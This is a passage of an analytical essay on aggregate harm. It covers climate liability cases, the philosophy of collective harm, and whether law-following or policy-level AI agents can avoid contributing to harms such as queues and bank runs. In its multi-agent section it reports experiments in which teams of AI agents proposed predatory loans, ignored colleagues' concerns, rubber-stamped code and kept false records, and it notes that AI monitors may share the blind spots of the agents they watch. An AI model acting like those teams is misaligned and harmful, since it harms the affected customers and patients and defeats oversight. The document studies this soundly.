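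Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, had a more conventional claim because he wanted to protect his own house from a flood. He sued the German energy company RWE, which objected that the harm was only a future possibility. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, held that RWE's past emissions could already give rise to obligations, as Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) explains.

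### What a contributor owes

In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court based the state's duty on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. A government that knows of a serious danger to its residents must take suitable measures against it. The duty applies to how the government manages the country's total emissions, so the claimants didn't have to show that any particular factory or driver had done wrong.

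The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, which the UN General Assembly had requested. It found that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, which includes regulating private companies. A state breaks international law by failing in that duty, rather than by emitting greenhouse gases as such. Granting licences for oil exploration could be part of such a failure.

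The opinion is not binding, but lawyers and governments now have to take it into account. In November 2026, the Dutch cabinet's *Reactie van het kabinet op het advies van het IGH inzake klimaatverandering* analysed for parliament what the opinion means for the Netherlands.

Companies are harder to sue than states because human rights treaties and the Paris climate agreement bind only states. In *Milieudefensie v. Shell* (2021), a court in The Hague relied instead on Dutch tort law, which requires people and companies to take the care that society expects of them. The judges used human rights and international guidelines for business to decide what society expects of an oil company. They ordered Shell to cut its net emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, to 45 per cent below 2019 levels by 2030.

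An appeal court cancelled the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, so the outcome depended on what the court could order.

A statute can provide a firmer basis. Since 2017, France has required large companies to identify and prevent serious harm from their activities. On 25 June 2026, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers produce when they burn its oil and gas (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*).

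### The defence that the activity was licensed

RWE raised the licence defence, arguing that it had always run its power stations in accordance with public law and that civil law would contradict public law if it made the company pay for doing so. According to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025), the Hamm court answered in 2017 that a claim could exist even if the company had complied with public law.

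Lliuya relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets property owners demand that someone stop an imminent interference with their property. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* notes that the person responsible must pay to prevent the interference, regardless of fault. The question was therefore whether Lliuya had to tolerate the danger, not whether RWE had behaved badly. A permit protects a company from punishment for running a power station, but the company's neighbours may still have rights against it.

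The 2021 *Shell* judgment drew a more useful distinction. The judges accepted that Shell had no additional duty to cut emissions that the EU's trading system already covered, but they didn't accept ordinary permits as an excuse for the rest. This distinction makes sense because legislators who set a cap have already decided how much harm to accept, whereas officials may be able to keep issuing ordinary permits without limit.

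If a court finds that a permitted activity breaches a civil duty, the activity was not lawful in every sense, which complicates the aggregation objection's use of "lawful". An AI agent that follows the law would then have to respect the civil duty as well as the permit. But it may have no way to know about the duty until a court rules, and a single instance can't see the combined contribution of all its developer's agents. A lawsuit is therefore more likely to change what a developer does across all its agents than what one instance decides.

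### The small share

The first court, in Essen, ruled against Lliuya in 2016. As Ashurst explains, the judges reasoned that the flood risk would remain even without RWE's emissions. They also found that gases from all sources mix in the air, so nobody could trace a particular harm to a particular company. In their view, even a major emitter such as RWE contributed too little to make the consequences significantly worse.

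The reasoning about removing one company's emissions uses the legal "but for" test, under which conduct causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works badly when many contributors cause one harm. Suppose 200 companies each produce half a per cent of all emissions. Removing any one of them leaves 99.5 per cent, and a flood might well happen anyway. All 200 would escape liability for a danger they created together.

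The Netherlands made a similar argument in *Urgenda*, since it produces only about half a per cent of the world's emissions. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected the argument for two reasons. First, any reduction helps, because the world can emit only a limited further amount before warming becomes dangerous. Second, almost every country could use the same excuse. If courts rejected it, they could hold each country to account for its own part, and all countries would be more likely to act.

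In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights likewise rejected the argument that one state's emissions are too small to matter. The court required only a real prospect that reasonable measures by Switzerland would have reduced the harm, not proof that they would have eliminated it. The International Court of Justice also held that a state can be responsible for its own breach even though many others contributed to climate change. But a state seeking compensation must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its loss.

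The Dutch judges' first answer depends on how the harm grows. A tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little warming whoever emits it, so avoiding a tonne always helps a little. At the hypothetical public office, the answer would apply only once a queue had formed. It would be weaker for a fishery that will collapse whether or not one boat stays in port.

Their other answer, an argument about incentives, doesn't depend on physics and would apply to AI developers as well as to states. It shows why a court should reject the small-share defence from a government with a duty to protect its residents. But it doesn't show how much of anyone's loss a company should pay for, which Lliuya had to establish.

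### Lliuya's claim against RWE

Lliuya's house is in Huaraz, a city at the foot of the Andes, below Lake Palcacocha. Water from a melting glacier feeds the lake, and he feared that falling ice or rock could send a flood down the valley. He wanted RWE to pay a share of the cost of flood defences equal to its share of global emissions. Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE landmark ruling against major greenhouse gas emitters* (2025) describes RWE as Europe's largest single emitter of carbon dioxide.

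He first put RWE's share at 0.47 per cent, based on a study of companies' past emissions, and a later estimate lowered it to 0.38 per cent. He sought about €17,000, which at the original share implies works costing about €3.6 million. A person responsible for a billionth of global emissions would owe about a third of a cent towards the same works. Proportional liability therefore protects a company from paying for everyone else, but it leaves little reason to sue anyone except the largest emitters.

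The case moved slowly after the 2017 decision to hear evidence. Judges and experts visited Huaraz in May 2022, and the court questioned the experts for two days in March 2025, according to EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025). The experts estimated about a one per cent chance that a flood would reach the house in the next 30 years. If one did, the water would probably be only a few centimetres deep and too slow to endanger the building.

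Section 1004 requires an imminent interference, and on 28 May 2025 the court ruled against Lliuya because it found this risk too small. The judges therefore never took evidence on whether RWE's emissions had helped to melt the glacier and increase the danger. They didn't allow a further appeal.

However, the judges accepted most of his legal argument. They said that a major emitter can in principle be liable for its proportionate share of the cost of protecting someone's property, even on another continent. Having a permit, or being one of many emitters, would not remove that liability. They thought a well-informed observer could have foreseen the danger by the mid-1960s. They also rejected the fear that everyone could then sue everyone else, because only a significant contribution counts. By their standard, RWE's fraction of a per cent was significant, but an ordinary person's emissions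 were not.

Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Germanwatch's *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025), a statement from an environmental group, calls the ruling legal history. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out that the passages on liability are *obiter dictum*, remarks that were not needed to decide the case and do not bind other courts. RWE (2025) said the attempt to create a precedent had failed, and that such liability would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry.

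The judges spent about 60 pages on liability, slightly more than on why Lliuya lost (Verfassungsblog, 2025). But they did not have to decide what share of a real flood risk was RWE's, which would have been the most difficult part. The case is therefore good evidence that a court can accept the principle of proportional liability, but no evidence that a claimant can prove the facts.

### What a court can order

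The court in *Urgenda* ordered the Netherlands to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Scientists had given a range of 25 to 40 per cent for rich countries as a group, and the judges chose the lowest figure. The state could decide how to reach the target.

The judges in Shell's appeal declined to do the same for a company. They thought climate scientists did not agree enough on the percentage that an individual company should meet. A global target of a 45 per cent cut doesn't mean that every company must cut by that much. For example, a gas supplier that replaces coal might have reason to grow while a coal company closes. TRT World's *Dutch appeals court overturns landmark climate ruling against Shell* reports that Shell's existing targets for its own operations already matched what the claimants wanted, so the dispute was mainly about its customers'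 emissions.

The judges also thought an order on those emissions would achieve nothing, because Shell could obey it by no longer reselling fuel bought from other producers, and competitors would take over that trade. This objection is more serious than the small-share argument because, if it is right, a cut by one company would not reduce the total at all. If Shell sold 100 fewer units and competitors sold 90 more, total sales would still fall by ten, but if competitors replaced all 100, the answer in *Urgenda* that every tonne helps would not apply.

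The environmental group Milieudefensie took its case against Shell to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Its lawyer, Roger Cox, argues in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak* that disagreement among scientists gave the appeal judges a range to choose from, as in *Urgenda*. The group also sees a contradiction between two Shell claims reported in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *'Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak'*, that an order would endanger energy supplies and that other companies would sell the same oil and gas instead. Both claims could be partly true, but each weakens the other.

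An independent legal adviser to the Supreme Court will give an opinion before the court rules. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) puts the judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027, while Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) puts it in the first half. In April 2026, Milieudefensie began a second case, asking a court to stop Shell from opening new oil and gas fields. A judge could order that without setting a percentage reduction, although Milieudefensie also wants gradual cuts after 2030.

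Judges have found it easier to tell a government to set a limit than to set one for a company themselves. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court criticised Switzerland for failing to calculate how much it could still emit, but left the figure and the measures to the Swiss authorities. A Dutch case brought for residents of Bonaire, a Caribbean island, has gone further. Nieuws.nl's *Hof* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 an appeal court told the state to keep working on binding national targets in line with the Paris Agreement while its appeal continues. These lawsuits force a government to adopt a cap rather than serving as a substitute for one.

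### Whether the matter belongs to legislators

Shell argues that lawmakers rather than judges should limit a company's emissions, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Germany's highest civil court accepted a similar view in a 2026 ruling on an environmental group's attempt to make BMW and Mercedes-Benz stop selling new petrol and diesel cars around the end of the decade. Chambers calls this the first final judgment by a top European civil court on whether civil law requires companies to cut emissions. The ruling didn't concern payment for damage, so it leaves room for a claim like Lliuya's, but it makes the Hamm court's optimism less representative of German law.

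The Dutch Supreme Court answered this objection in *Urgenda*. It held that judges may order a government to meet its legal obligations, while politicians decide how to do so, whether by closing coal plants, taxing flights or some other means.

American judges have been more cautious. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states, New York City and three land trusts sued five power companies that together produced about a tenth of US emissions. The claimants argued that the emissions were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares, and asked for a limit on them that would fall each year. The eight justices who took part split equally on whether the claimants could sue, which let the case go ahead, but unanimously ruled against them.

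The Clean Air Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the job of deciding whether and how to regulate these emissions. Federal judges could therefore no longer regulate them through judge-made federal law, whether or not the agency had acted. Justice Ginsburg added that an expert agency can study costs and energy needs better than a judge who sees only the evidence in one case. The Court left open whether claimants could sue under state law.

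The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are testing that possibility. In 2018 they sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy for money towards the costs of heat, drought and wildfire. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026), their claims include nuisance and trespass and are based on both the production of fossil fuels and advertising that allegedly misled people about the climate. Colorado's highest court let the case proceed, and the companies appealed.

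The justices heard the appeal on 5 October 2026. The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, argued that a victory for Boulder would let about 90,000 municipalities make energy policy by asking juries for damages. Chief Justice Roberts raised the prospect of copycat lawsuits in every state (Woodruff, 2026, *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*). Justice Kagan compared the case to lawsuits against tobacco and opioid companies, which had also allegedly misled the public.

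Her comparison could help Boulder, but it would help less with aggregate harm. If Boulder wins because the companies deceived people, a court will have punished deception, which was never lawful. A victory based only on selling fuel would be a much better precedent for suing lawful contributors. The Pulse of NH's *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* quotes another comparison from Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell. He argued that if someone in California released a computer virus that caused damage in Colorado, nobody would think that only federal law could provide a remedy. His point about which law applies is fair, but releasing a virus is normally a crime.

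The appeal may settle very little. In *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court also asked both sides to argue whether it has the power to hear the case at this stage. Justice Alito is not taking part, and CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* explains that a four-to-four split would leave the Colorado ruling in place. *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) notes that the case was still undecided on 20 November 2026. No decision is expected before spring 2027, according to Aspen Public Radio's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026).

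Two states have tried to avoid the complaint that judges are making policy by passing climate superfund laws, which charge large fossil fuel companies for the cost of adapting to climate change. Vermont passed its law in May 2024 and New York followed that December. New York's law applied to companies responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions worldwide between 2000 and 2024. Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026) explains that these companies would have paid $75 billion over 25 years, in proportion to their emissions. A company with 4 per cent of the covered emissions would have owed $3 billion, or $120 million a year, and the state would not have had to prove that the company was at fault.

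New York's legislators had decided who should pay and how to divide the bill, but two federal judges blocked the law, on 31 August and 23 September 2026. New York argued that the law sought payment for past emissions, not limits on future ones. Dechert's *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted* (2026) reports that Chief Judge Sannes thought this made no difference, because Congress had left domestic emissions to federal regulators. Both judges also found that charging foreign producers would interfere with US foreign policy. Senator Liz Krueger, a sponsor of the law, replied in WXXI News' *Federal judge strikes down NY climate change law* (2026) that raising revenue is a normal power of a legislature and quite different from a lawsuit.

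New York appealed both rulings on 23 October 2026. Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026) notes that Vermont's law remains in effect while a court considers a challenge to it. Thirteen other states considered similar laws in 2026, according to Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026).

The federal government has given up much of its power over these emissions. In 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, on which its regulations depended. According to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York's Climate Change* (2026), Chief Judge Sannes held that the withdrawal did not free New York to act, because Congress had left the decision to the agency even if the agency decided to do nothing. Sending a dispute back to the body with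 the right expertise is reasonable if that body intends to deal with it, but here the result may be that nobody does.

These American rulings depend heavily on the Clean Air Act. A company selling AI agents could use the same defence only if Congress had given a federal agency comparable authority over the harm. A federal AI law could therefore help companies defend against such claims even if regulators rarely used it.

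### Suing an AI developer

Suppose the hypothetical public office spends €10 million on temporary staff to clear its backlog of 250,000 requests, and one company's assistants wrote 120,000 of the 300,000 extra requests that caused it. If a court followed the Hamm judges' approach, the office could ask the company for 40 per cent of the cost, or €4 million. The company could not defeat the claim merely by showing that it was allowed to sell the assistants, or that there would have been a backlog without them.

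Climate claimants can rely on a well-understood physical mechanism. The office's evidence is nearly as good, because its staff can measure how long each request takes. But when a harm has no countable unit, such as a slow loss of expertise, a judge who accepted the Hamm court's principle would still have no way to calculate a defendant's share.

A lack of records also makes it difficult to work out each contributor's share of the harm. TRT World cites an estimate that Shell has produced 2.1 per cent of global emissions since 1854. Researchers could make that estimate because companies have kept track of how much oil, gas and coal they extract. By contrast, an office that receives a letter may not know whether an AI model wrote it, or which one. Developers may hold usage logs that a judge could order them to disclose, but they have no such logs for models that people run on their own computers.

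Climate cases are also easier because there are few large emitters, and base models similarly come from few companies. A rule that counts only significant contributions could therefore apply to those companies without making every household a defendant. They resemble oil companies, since users decide what to file just as drivers decide how much fuel to burn. The Paris ruling on TotalEnergies suggests that a court may hold the supplier accountable even so. But the *Shell* appeal gives reason to doubt that an order against one developer would work, because if its assistants stopped drafting appeals, many households would use a competitor's.

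The hardest problem is that people have a right to do some of the acts that add up to harm. A household has a right to appeal against a wrong tax bill, whereas nobody has a right to flood Lliuya's house. A judge who made the company pay for the queue of appeals would be charging it for helping people use their rights. A claim would be easier to justify against a company whose assistants booked every table in town and cancelled most of them, because those bookings do little good to offset the harm.

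Households could instead sue the state for letting the queue grow. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time in many disputes, and the Strasbourg court has long held that a lasting backlog does not excuse delay. As in *Urgenda* and *Yahey*, the claimants would not have to choose among thousands of contributors, because one government has the power to hire staff or limit automated requests. Such a suit would not work where no single government controls the market or resource. It could also be slow. Lliuya waited almost ten years for his judgment, and Boulder's lawsuit has not reached trial after eight.

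## The case that every rule for single acts fails, legal or moral

Permits, caps and lawsuits are all attempts to repair the law. Some people who take the aggregation objection seriously think the trouble comes from judging each action separately, by any standard, rather than from the law itself. In their view, developers would gain nothing by replacing law-following AI with an AI that follows ethics or its user's wishes.

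The clearest example is an AI that does what its user wants. Each household at the hypothetical public office wants its justified appeal filed, so a loyal agent files it, and 100,000 loyal agents produce the same queue as 100,000 lawful ones. Moral rules such as "do not lie" and "do not steal" don't prevent the queue either, because the appeals are honest and take nothing that belongs to anyone else. An agent that tries to avoid causing harm is a harder case, because it first has to work out whether one appeal causes any.

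### Bandits, torturers and a Sunday drive

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village. Each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice.

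Glover thought it absurd that the bandits could escape blame this way. He proposed that if a hundred acts together cause noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. But he did not extend this to outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as an election, where one vote may change nothing. Several of the worst aggregate harms, including bank runs and collapsed fisheries, have such thresholds.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly raises the current on each of a thousand victims. The victims end up in agony, although no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. In a chapter on "mistakes in moral mathematics", Parfit argued that people go wrong when they ignore tiny effects on very many people, ignore small chances of very large effects, or look only at what one act does. He thought that an act that harms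 nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Parfit's principle for harms that people cause together applies when each person knows the facts and believes that enough others will act the same way. It would condemn the torturers, who know what their colleagues are doing. An AI instance that files one appeal usually lacks this knowledge.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, doubted that ordinary contributors to climate change do wrong. He imagined taking a petrol-hungry car for a Sunday drive for fun. Climate change will happen whether or not he goes, and his exhaust could not cause it alone. He compared the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already going to flood. He considered a long list of moral principles and found none that clearly made the drive wrong. He concluded that governments have a duty to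 act and that citizens should press them to do so. If he is right, even an AI with excellent morals would take the drive, and only a limit on everyone's driving would help.

### Counting the risk

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replied that an act which will probably do nothing can still carry a serious risk. His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect is one more chicken ordered.

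The same arithmetic works for larger numbers. Suppose that every 1,000th act triggers 1,000 units of harm, and nobody knows how many acts came before. The expected harm of one act is then

(1/1,000) × 1,000 = 1 unit

An agent that weighs this one unit of expected harm against the benefit should go ahead if the act is worth two units to its user, and decline if it is worth half a unit. Ten thousand acts set off the trigger ten times and do 10,000 units of harm, which matches the total of 10,000 agents' estimates of one unit each. In this case, a moral per-action target takes account of the total harm, even though no agent knows what the total is.

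Kagan also thought that cases like Parfit's torturers contain hidden triggers. The victim reports no pain at the start and agony at the end, so some press of a button must change the report. Julia Nefsky (2011), in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, argued that this doesn't settle the matter, because pain may be vague in the way baldness is. A man who loses his hairs one at a time ends up bald, although no single hair makes the difference. If some harms are like that, there may be no trigger for Kagan's calculation to use. The slow loss of expertise is a plausible example, since no single essay written by a chatbot makes a capable student incapable. Nefsky later argued (2017) that a person can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. That would give the agent a reason to hold back, but no way to quantify it.

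In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019), Mark Budolfson accepted that triggers exist but disputed Kagan's estimate of the odds. Long supply chains have slack, because shops throw food away and wholesalers hold stock. One purchase may therefore be much less likely to change production than its share of total sales implies. The expected effect of one act can be far smaller than the average effect of all of them, and a well-informed buyer may know this.

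### When the calculation fails

A bank run shows how much depends on what the agent knows about others. Suppose a bank with 10,000 customers fails if 6,000 of them withdraw their savings on the same day, and that the failure does €100 million of harm. A customer's agent is considering a withdrawal that would earn its user an extra €50 a year elsewhere. The result of Kagan's calculation depends on what the other 9,999 customers will do:

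| What the other customers do | Does the bank fail? | Chance that this withdrawal is decisive | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number withdraw, with every number equally likely | About four times in ten | 1 in 10,000 | €10,000 |
| Each decides independently, with a 1 per cent chance of withdrawing | Almost never | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| All use copies of one agent, which react identically | Whenever the copies decide to withdraw | Zero | Zero |

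In the first row, an agent that cares about harm should leave the money where it is, and in the second it can safely move the money. The danger is in the third row, where all 10,000 copies withdraw. The bank would still fail with 9,999 withdrawals, so each copy is right to conclude that its own withdrawal makes no difference. Each also has a good reason to hurry, because its user would lose money by staying. A perfectly informed agent that counts only the effects of its own act therefore joins the run.

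Kagan's method works better for the public office once a queue exists. A request takes a thousandth of the office's working day, so it delays every later request by about half a minute. If 2,000 requests arrive on each of the next 100 working days and the queue persists, one request adds 200 working days of waiting in total. If a day's wait costs the average household €1, that request costs other households €200, so an agent should file an appeal that could recover €500 but not one that could recover €100. The method therefore sorts requests by what is at stake, which a test of lawfulness does not do.

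Before there is a queue, however, the same calculation puts the harm at almost nothing. If the office reports that it received 800 requests yesterday and has room for 1,000, each agent can reasonably conclude that one more will do no damage. But if 500 agents read that figure and file this morning on top of the usual demand, the office receives 1,300. So a moral per-action target avoids the aggregation objection only if the agent can estimate its marginal effect and those effects add up to the total. Up-to-date information from the office would help with the first condition, but it wouldn't help in the bank case, where the marginal effects are zero and the total is €100 million.

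### Choosing for every copy at once

Policy-level choice is meant for cases like the bank. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they face the same situation, so an agent can consider what would happen if all of them did what it is about to do. This is closer to forecasting than when a person asks "what if everyone did that?" knowing that everyone won't.

The agent would first describe its situation in general terms, such as "a customer of this bank could earn more elsewhere". It would estimate how many copies face that situation, compare the results of the rules they could all follow, and apply the best rule to its own user. The bank fails if every copy moves the money today, while 10,000 customers lose a little interest if none does. Under a third rule, each copy moves the money on a day picked at random from the next 30. About 333 customers would then leave on a typical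 day, giving the bank time to raise its rates or borrow. The copies can do this without exchanging messages, and each user gives up at most a month of extra interest.

Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason like this. One copy's choice doesn't cause the others to choose the same way, and some theorists think only the effects an act causes should count. A developer can largely avoid the dispute, because training its model to spread withdrawals over a month causes all the copies to behave that way. Ordinary reasoning about consequences therefore supports the training.

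Spreading out withdrawals barely inconveniences users, but other policies would burden them more. The public office can handle only 50,000 of the 300,000 extra requests, so a rule that all copies could follow might be to file only the most valuable sixth. Like a cap, this would leave justified appeals unfiled, and an agent that followed the rule without telling its user would be disloyal. Copies could also hold back for the wrong reason. Landlords' agents that consider what would happen if they all raised the rent might favor doing so because their clients would earn more.

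### What Anthropic tells Claude about scale

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants most of its Claude models to have, contains an explicit version of policy-level choice. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them, because Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Some requests may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. Claude can answer others even if most users mean harm, because they could do little harm with the answer.

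The exercise is mainly about users' differing intentions. In Anthropic's example, people ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, and Claude has to consider the few who might want to hurt someone. In the public office case, nobody has bad intentions. Claude could still use the exercise to ask what happens to the office if 100,000 households send the same request, but it would have to count harmless answers rather than look for harmful users.

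Anthropic comes closer to addressing aggregate harm when it discusses Claude's influence on opinions. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and the document warns against making everyone's views alike. A single nudge would be lawful and almost harmless. Anthropic also says Claude should be cautious about acting on its own judgment, partly because its mistakes can be duplicated across conversations. It asks Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed.

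These passages mention that copies can repeat an error, but they contain no instruction for Claude to treat its copies' choices as linked to its own when it adds up the effects of harmless acts. Some other guidance could have the opposite effect, since Claude should give less weight to a harm if its own contribution makes little difference, for instance because the information is freely available. This is sensible for a question about household chemicals, but in the bank run the same reasoning would excuse every copy.

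The firmest rules in the document, such as the ban on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, apply to single actions. Anthropic designed them that way for predictability, and it accepts that Claude could unknowingly contribute to an outcome such as a pandemic without breaking any of them.

### Rival models, separate contexts and unknown totals

An agent that makes policy-level choices is choosing only for instances that decide as it does. Suppose one developer's agents serve 40,000 of the 100,000 households and would file 120,000 of the extra requests. If they file none of them, the office still receives 380,000 requests in a year, 130,000 more than it can handle. This roughly halves the backlog, but only their own users go without the extra requests, and some would switch to a rival.

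Models from rival companies may be more alike than people expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is good evidence that switching suppliers won't make agents independent. It is weaker evidence that one company's agent could predict a rival agent's choices about a bank or a court, because models that give the same wrong answers may still act differently for a user.

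Instances of the same model can also differ in what they know. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* points out that many exist only long enough to complete one small task and never learn its wider purpose. One instance may know that its user is about to be evicted, while another knows only that it has a form to complete, so they may not recognise that they face the same choice.

Even instances that recognise the problem rarely know how many copies are running or how many requests the office can handle. The best rule for 1,000 copies could be disastrous for a million. The developer knows much more about total use, so it could give its agents an estimate of that total, set a limit itself or instruct them to spread their requests out. That would move the decision from the instance to the company, which still could not see what its competitors' agents were doing.

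### Teams of well-behaved agents

Researchers at Anthropic and two outside research programmes have tested whether good behaviour in single agents carries over to a group. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client, with the model playing managers, specialists and interns who worked together by e-mail. In the other two, a team of AI programmers built software either to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each task set a business goal against an ethical one. For example, false news stories attracted more views, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

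AI graders scored the consultancy's proposals for business value and for how well they fitted principles adapted from Claude's constitution. The software tasks had direct measures, such as the share of sepsis cases missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents, and the gaps were widest in the consultancy. Shen and colleagues describe one scenario in which a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, because it considered this predatory, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that refinanced automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

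Across the consultancy scenarios, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect score, but they still scored 2.27 points higher after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Crowdworkers who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38.

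Records of the agents' work suggest two causes. Managers divided the job into narrow parts, and an agent preparing financial projections or searching the web rarely considered whether the whole plan was acceptable. Some agents raised concerns, but other agents ignored their e-mails and later stopped writing to them. Programmers who reviewed work often ran the existing tests and approved it.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, narrowed the gap on most tasks. The teams' ethics deficit fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 on the news task, although single agents and teams both behaved better than before. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. One scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and the other struggled to work in a team at all. So the result refutes the assumption that a team must be as well behaved as its members,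 but it doesn't show that teams of agents always behave worse.

The experiment is less direct evidence for the aggregation objection. Shen and colleagues based the consultancy scenarios on conduct that US regulators had alleged was unlawful, so a law-following agent should have refused some of what the teams proposed. The harm also ends up in a single document, which a person can read and reject, as the human raters in effect did. A per-action target would work here if someone applied it to the team's final proposal, but it would not work for 10,000 withdrawals that are each acceptable on their own.

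Other experiments study how agents influence one another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups in which agents tend to adopt the opinions of those around them, and found that individually aligned agents could settle into a stable misaligned state. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can magnify biases or even overturn agents' individual preferences. The effects did not grow in proportion to group size, so a test with ten agents may not predict how a thousand would behave. In an informal experiment in *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a team drifted into keeping false records, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. The households' agents, by contrast, never meet, so training agents to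 resist social pressure would not help with the queue. Simulations in which agents draw on a shared resource are closer to that problem.

### Standards for the whole system

If no test of single acts is enough, the standard could apply to the system in which the agents operate. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for a related danger. It argues that most safety research assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as one system. In its account, AGI could instead emerge as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that divide work among themselves. One agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could have written alone. Developers who tested each agent separately could therefore miss what the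 group can do.

Tomašev and colleagues want four layers of defence: rules for the markets where agents deal with one another, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the network, and regulation. They don't rely on the standards for individual agents alone. The market rules would separate agents from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and a person might have to check a payment or message before it took effect. In earlier work on agent economies, Tomašev and colleagues suggested that the degree of separation could vary by sector, with stricter testing where the risks are higher.

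A gateway would suit the public office well, because it could count all the agents' requests and slow them down before a queue formed. Having people check each request would be much harder to sustain. At five minutes each, 2,000 daily requests would need about 21 full-time reviewers, and the queue might form at the gateway instead.

The plan also depends on the layers failing for different reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If each of four layers misses one dangerous pattern in ten, and their failures are independent, only one in 10,000 gets past all of them. But if AI models do the monitoring and share the blind spots of the agents they watch, the figure could be as high as one in ten. Researchers have found similar errors across different companies' models, so this is a practical concern for anyone who plans to use one AI system to supervise another.

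## The case that law-following AI survives the objection

Markets, gateways and monitors work better if the agents inside them follow the rules. Supporters of law-following AI think the law is the best source of those rules. They also think the aggregation objection is directed at a claim they never made.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare law with the moral values that a company might otherwise train into its model. Elected legislatures make laws in public, while a few employees choose a model's values. When Google's image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, many people took it as a sign that the company's politics had shaped its product. Lawyers also broadly agree that law comes from constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions, whereas ethics has no agreed list of sources. Legal rules tend to be more precise than moral ones, and courts can settle disagreements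 about what a law requires.

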